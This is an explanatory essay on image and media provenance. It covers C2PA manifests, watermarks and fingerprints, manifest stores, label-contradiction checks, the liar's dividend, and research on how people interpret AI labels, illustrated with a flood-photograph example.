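Whether a search still works after a screenshot depends on what the screenshot includes. If the stranger captures the whole screen, with the post's text and buttons around a small picture, the benchmark's results suggest that the search will probably fail. If the stranger trims the screenshot to the photograph, it is more like another resized copy, and both soft bindings have a fair chance of working. In its own example, C2PA assumes that the watermark survives a screenshot, which is more optimistic than the benchmark's results justify.

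The AI tool may attach a manifest recording its edit and add its own watermark, but the platform will probably strip the manifest when the stranger reposts the picture. A fingerprint search might still find the newspaper's manifest, because a fingerprint that tolerates an edit is, as the researchers write, "by design, not a tamper detector". A careless website could then present the raised water as the newspaper's work.

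Once the newspaper's picture has been found, though, software can compare it with the altered copy to look for the edit. In the benchmark, the researchers edited between 1% and 25% of each test picture. DINOv2-S ranked the original first for 93% of these edited images. Software then lined up each pair and marked where they differed. When it started with the right original, its average F1 score was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect outline of the edit and missed areas and false alarms lower the score. Replaced text was easy to locate, at 0.93, and areas filled in by AI were the hardest, at 0.56. A person comparing the two flood pictures could see that the water had moved from the doorsteps to the windowsills.

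At every step, the resident's phone still has the original and the newspaper still has the file it received. The soft bindings help people find out whom to ask for those files.

### A store compared with a register

A manifest store can provide outside evidence to corroborate a record, as an archive's register of incoming and outgoing letters does. In a reversal attack on the flood photograph, an earlier entry in a store could show that the camera's version came first. Young and colleagues see this as a possible use for a distributed system of stores.

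If the newspaper signs the manifest and also runs the store, the store helps readers find the newspaper's statement but doesn't independently confirm it. For the store to serve as a register that corroborates the statement, an independent operator would have to record when the manifest arrived and prevent anyone, including the newspaper, from changing that entry unnoticed.

Entries in a register are also numbered consecutively, so a missing entry leaves a gap. Finding nothing in a manifest store is much less informative, because the picture may never have been registered, the search may have missed it, the reader may have searched the wrong store, or somebody may have deleted the entry. A store could publish numbered lists of its entries, without the pictures or personal details, so that outsiders could notice deletions.

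A clerk looks up a letter by its number, date or sender, and so needs to know something about its business. A store can start from the picture alone, which helps someone who has found it online. But it doesn't supply the missing business context, so it might lead from the flood photograph to the newspaper, but not to the town's claim for relief money.

### Who runs the store, and who can write to it

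C2PA expects news organisations, watermark vendors and other companies to run manifest stores. A reader's browser or news app would search the well-known ones automatically, or ask a shared service which store holds the manifest for a given watermark. Young and colleagues leave open whether a central collection or a decentralised one would work better.

C2PA also maintains a list of approved watermarking and fingerprinting methods, so that software can identify which one it is handling. In September 2026 the list had 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, the ISCC code is the only one of the nine fingerprints that is an open standard covering several kinds of media. Most of the others are proprietary services, so a reader who wants to repeat a search depends on the company that sells the service.

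Anyone who can write to a store can put false histories in it. C2PA gives the example of a forger who destroys the watermark in a journalist's recording, adds a new one, and registers a manifest with a made-up origin. The lookup then works correctly and returns the forger's manifest. C2PA answers that the listener will notice who signed the manifest, but that helps only if the listener knows whose signature to expect. It helps even less when the signature belongs to a software company, since the journalist and the forger may have used the same program.

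An operator could require registrants to prove who they are, but this would exclude people who need to stay anonymous. A less drastic rule would accept anyone's manifest, keep every competing entry for similar pictures, and show the date each arrived. The earliest entry wouldn't necessarily be the true one, but a forger who registered a picture after a newspaper had done so could not hide the newspaper's entry.

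### What a search gives away

Stores create a privacy problem for people on both sides of a search. Someone who uploads a picture tells the operator that they have it and are curious about it, which could endanger a reporter checking leaked footage. C2PA's procedure also allows software to send only the fingerprint or watermark value, which reveals less.

A fingerprint still reveals some of what the original picture looked like. The benchmark's researchers trained a program to turn DINOv2-S fingerprints back into thumbnails, which had recognisable colours, layout and types of object. Using these thumbnails to search among 5,000 originals, they found the right one 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. Anyone who can read a manifest can read the fingerprint in it, so a newspaper that blurs a face in a published picture should not include a fingerprint of the unblurred version. Scrambling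 the fingerprint with a secret key reduced the success rate to chance for anyone without the key, but readers would then have to ask the key's owner to run the search.

The greater danger is that a history can be recovered against the wishes of the person who removed it. Suppose the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario strips her name from the footage, not knowing that her software has also added a watermark and stored the manifest. Anyone who reads the watermark could then recover her name. C2PA recommends that operators let creators redact or remove what they have stored. This conflicts with using the store as a register, because a record is poor evidence against an author who can delete it. The operator could delete the personal details and keep a dated note that an entry existed.

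### When the operator closes

If a store shuts down, the number in a picture's watermark no longer refers to any manifest. A reader can still compute the picture's fingerprint but has nowhere to search for a match. In Microsoft's list, a readable watermark whose manifest is missing from the store supports no conclusion by itself.

Signed manifests are unusually easy to rescue, however. A paper register's authority depends on who has kept it, but a manifest's signature can be checked wherever the manifest ends up, provided someone has also kept the certificates and timestamps. Each manifest can include its own watermark identifier and fingerprint, so a successor to the original store could rebuild the search index from the manifests alone. An alliance of archives like the one proposed for TrustChain could hold copies of the manifests. The original store's record of when each manifest arrived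 would be harder to replace, unless the store had regularly deposited signed copies elsewhere.

The successor would also need the watermark's decoder. Young and colleagues warn that an operator may be unable to move a fingerprint database from an old method to a new one. The new method needs the pictures themselves, and many stores may have kept only codes and manifests.

The same fingerprinting method can give different codes on different computers. When the benchmark tested identical files on two types of processor, one older method, the Marr–Hildreth hash, gave different codes for 89% of them. For 23 of the 200 files, the two codes differed too much to match. PDQ and ISCC gave identical codes on both machines. An operator who expects anyone to search the store in 2046 should choose a method like those two, publish its exact specification, and deposit test pictures with their correct codes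 alongside the manifests.

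## What follows when a label is missing, or when two labels disagree?

Most people who see the flood photograph online will find no provenance label on it. What they can conclude from the missing label depends on how many genuine pictures have one, and at present very few do.

### How much a missing label proves

Suppose a platform has 1,000 pictures of floods, of which 900 are authentic and 100 are AI fakes. Some of the authentic pictures have a signed credential from a camera, and none of the fakes do. A picture chosen at random has a 10% chance of being fake. The table shows how that chance changes if the picture has no credential. All the figures are illustrative.

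| Authentic pictures with a credential | Authentic pictures without one | Fakes without one | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 882 | 100 | 10.2% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18.2% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 52.6% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 91.7% |

If *c* is the share of authentic pictures with a credential, a missing credential has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − *c*) in favour of a fake. The ratio is 1.02 in the first row, which is almost no evidence, and 100 in the last. IPTC's crawler found manifests in only 0.22% of the web images it checked, so even the first row probably overstates *c*.

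The strength of a missing credential as evidence of fakery depends on the share of authentic pictures that still have credentials when they reach the reader. If cameras signed 90% of authentic pictures but platforms stripped nine in ten of those credentials, only 81 of the 900 authentic pictures would still have one. A picture without a credential would then have a 10.9% chance of being fake, compared with 52.6% if platforms stripped none.

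A missing AI label, by contrast, makes a picture less likely to be fake. If AI companies labelled 60 of the 100 fakes and nobody labelled the authentic pictures, a picture with no AI label would have only a 4.3% chance of being fake. But this assumes that the labels stay on. Someone who wants to deceive people will try to remove the label, so a missing label is least reassuring for the pictures that matter most.

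*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a detector to this kind of calculation. In its example, 30% of political recordings are synthetic, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If nobody signs recordings, one that passes the detector has a 96% chance of being genuine. If people sign 90% of genuine recordings, the chance drops to 69% for an unsigned recording that passes. The paper assumes that nobody can forge a signed manifest, which the Nikon and Pixel cases contradict. Forgery would make signed recordings less credible than the paper implies, but it would hardly change the result for unsigned ones.

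### When a manifest and a watermark contradict each other

A file can also have two labels that contradict each other about its origin. C2PA software checks the manifest's signature and a watermark detector checks the pixels, but neither checks the other label. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that an AI-generated image can pass both checks while its manifest describes only human editing. This can happen without anyone breaking a signature, because C2PA doesn't require signers to declare that a picture came from AI, or signing programs to look for an existing watermark.

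The proposed remedy is to run both checks and compare the results:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | No evidence from either | Evidence of AI origin, but no history |
| Valid manifest | Only the manifest's account | Agreement if the manifest declares AI, a contradiction if it doesn't |

To test this, the researchers generated 500 images. They prepared one set with neither label, one with only a watermark, one with a watermark and an honest manifest, and one with a watermark and a misleading manifest. They made three more misleading sets from images they had compressed, slightly cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The combined check sorted all 3,500 files correctly. By contrast, a public C2PA verification site described the same picture as AI-generated or as edited by a person, depending on which manifest it had. Its only warning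 was that it didn't recognise the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves.

The perfect score comes from a limited test, which included no genuine photographs and only one, unusually robust, watermark. The detector needed 75% of the watermark's 256 bits to be correct, and even the worst-damaged image kept 90%. That threshold is eight standard deviations above chance, so accidental matches should be extremely rare. But if a weaker watermark had failed, nothing would have contradicted the misleading manifest, which Nemecek and colleagues consider arguably more dangerous than a visible contradiction. The researchers also had the detector. Many companies keep theirs private, so a newspaper could run this check only for the watermarks it can read.

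The check is still worth adding because it needs no new technology and catches something both existing checks miss, but it can't establish which label is wrong. If someone copied an AI company's watermark onto the resident's genuine photograph, the check would report the same contradiction as it would for a fake.

### Reversal attacks

Two accurate labels can also leave people with a false impression. In the reversal attack on the flood photograph, an official uses an AI tool to erase one floating branch, and the tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. Young and colleagues compare two ways of displaying this. A simple checker finds the AI company's watermark and reports that the picture is synthetic or AI-modified. A fuller one also retrieves the manifest, displays the original as a thumbnail and marks the edited area. Readers can then see that only the branch was removed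 and that the water was in the original.

An attacker can also do the reverse and use a stolen certificate to make an AI image look camera-made. Marking the edited area does not help here, because the manifest itself is false. A checker can detect the forgery only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. In a third attack, someone changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata so that an old disaster seems to be happening now. A checker that displays only signed details would leave out the false date.

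Showing where an image was edited seems clearly worthwhile, but readers still have to judge whether the edit matters. Even a small edit can matter if it changes the street sign that shows which town flooded.

The other remedy, showing the public only high-confidence results, has a more serious drawback. If a platform recompressed the official's picture, the hash would no longer match, and a strict tool would hide the thumbnail that exposes the trick, unless it showed the original for comparison without a verdict. Young and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that journalists and civil society groups may also need weaker signals, because they combine such signals with other evidence. They add that if people become suspicious of unlabelled media, public tools may have to report that provenance could not be established.

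### The liar's dividend

The official could skip the AI tool and say the photograph is fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the gain from such a lie the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can plausibly claim it is fake.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a scandal fake. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real politician's scandal. Some then read a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

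Pooled across four of the experiments, lying about a written report raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. The false denial also won over some supporters of the other party. It did better than silence or an apology and at least as well as a plain denial, so much of the gain may come from denying the story at all rather than from mentioning fakes. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

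The lie helped against video in only one of four comparisons. That is reassuring, but the data come from 2021 and 2022, before apps such as Sora let almost anyone make convincing video. The comparison in which the lie helped came from the later of the two video experiments, when more participants had heard of deepfakes. The researchers also note that that experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger.

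A case from Sudan suggests that people don't always believe a false claim that a recording is AI-made. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-made, arguing that anyone could now imitate a voice. Some people replied that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) concluded that his claim deceived relatively fewer people than an actual deepfake did.

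*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by falsely saying that someone cloned the voice. This claim can have "procedural value" even if the judges don't believe it. Presumably the prosecution then has to spend time and money answering it.

None of the politicians' scandals in these studies came with a provenance label, so the studies don't show whether signing a recording would reduce the liar's dividend. The answer depends partly on how people understand the labels.

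### How people read labels

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), 595 people in the United States and Britain rated nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again with C2PA-style provenance details. The details helped with deceptive composites, which are pictures assembled from several sources. On a five-point scale, belief in the claims about those pictures fell by 0.92 for lifestyle posts and 0.82 for national ones.

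Problems with the provenance data reduced trust in honest items almost as much. Participants who saw one genuine news article with its details marked "incomplete" trusted it 0.48 points less than those who saw it with normal details. For another genuine article, whose details were marked "invalid", the difference was 1.13 points. One participant wrote that it wasn't clear whether "invalid" meant the item had failed a check or the check itself had gone wrong. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each case used only one article. But a platform that resizes the newspaper's signed photograph and leaves the old manifest in place would produce this kind of warning on a genuine picture.

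People also draw conclusions when a label is missing. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts paired true or false claims with human-made or AI images, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, one saw correct "AI-Generated" labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

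| | Effect of having AI labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, human-made image | More people believed it |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

So participants treated the label as a verdict on the claim, although it concerned only the image. Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI images, which people correctly rejected 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people became slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones, falling from 0.47 to 0.41 on a measure where zero is guessing. They also relied on the labels when a third were wrong. Even so, about three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

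Similar effects occur with other kinds of label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which warnings on some items made the unmarked ones seem more credible, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. It also describes an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles, in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Most social media feeds now look like such a mix.

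A label can change what people think of a text without changing its influence on them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a study of a representative sample of British adults, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Telling them that AI or a human expert had written it did not significantly change how much it persuaded them.

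Better wording may help, but it is harder to achieve in a short label. Some participants in Feng and colleagues' study asked for green icons on trustworthy items and red icons on untrustworthy ones. These icons would be quick to read, but they would present a check on a file's history as a judgment about whether its content is true.

### Should people distrust unlabelled content?

Susser and colleagues point out that anyone can remove signed metadata, so a checker can deter removal only by treating missing metadata as a reason for doubt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* endorses this approach as "a price on not signing". Among other measures, it proposes that India's Election Commission make parties sign every recording they publish, so that voters would have grounds to doubt an unsigned "leak".

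That example also shows how the rule would make it easier for a politician to dismiss a true leak. Parties sign the recordings they want people to believe, but a damaging recording is more likely to come from a driver or a junior official with an old phone. The book measures the liar's dividend on a genuine unsigned recording as the chance that an unsigned recording is fake. By its calculation, that chance rises from 4% to 31% when 90% of genuine recordings are signed.

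Some witnesses' recordings have no label because their phones don't support signing or a platform has removed the data. Other witnesses are afraid to sign, like the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario, whose credentials could expose her. Young and colleagues give the example of citizens recording human rights abuses, and ask the industry to work on display choices and media literacy so that people don't dismiss genuine media because it has no label.

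The disagreement is partly about which pictures to count. In the flood example, a picture without a credential had a 52.6% chance of being fake when 90% of authentic pictures had one. In a poor district where only 5% of authentic pictures had one, the chance would be 10.5%, barely above the starting 10%. A reader who applied the national rate in that district would wrongly distrust nearly everyone who had filmed the flood.

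Medieval diplomatics offers a better rule, which is to judge a charter by the habits of the office that supposedly issued it. A missing seal is suspicious if that office sealed everything. Likewise, if the newspaper signs all its photographs and its website still shows the signatures, an unsigned picture on that site is worth questioning. A missing signature is no reason to question a picture from an unknown resident.

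Susser and colleagues would rather use AI watermarks to estimate how much synthetic content is circulating, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease without testing each person. This would avoid accusing individual witnesses, and a few missed watermarks would matter less. The estimate would give a reader a better starting probability that the flood photograph is genuine, but it wouldn't settle the question.

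### Presumptions and inquiry

Archivists and courts can act on incomplete evidence because their presumptions are rebuttable. In archives and under draft Rule 901(c), such a presumption determines who has to produce evidence next. Overturning it requires new evidence, not just the possibility of a fake, as in *State v. Amyda*.

A trusted manifest could justify a similar presumption that its contents are correct. That presumption would have to be weak for now, since Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence. A missing label would normally create no presumption either way. If a manifest and a watermark disagreed, the presumption that the manifest is correct would lapse, but the picture would not be presumed fake.

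An examiner would then look for evidence that separates the possible explanations. If the flood photograph's manifest described a camera picture but a detector found an AI watermark, the inquiry might go like this:

| Possible explanation | What the examiner would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Someone generated the picture and signed it as human work | No original on the phone, and no matching pictures from neighbours |
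| Someone retouched a genuine photograph with an AI tool | An original that differs in one area |
| Someone copied an AI watermark onto the genuine photograph | An original that shows the same scene throughout but has no watermark |

A liar could exploit this approach too. An official who planted an AI watermark on the resident's photograph could offer the detector's result as evidence of fabrication, and that might satisfy the first step of the draft rule. The resident would then have to find the original file. A judge could limit the damage by asking the official where the marked copy came from.

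A platform can't hold such an inquiry before it displays a post. It could accurately state that two records conflict and link to both. But the experiment with "incomplete" and "invalid" labels suggests that many viewers would take the notice to mean the picture is fake, so platforms should test the wording on genuine photographs first.
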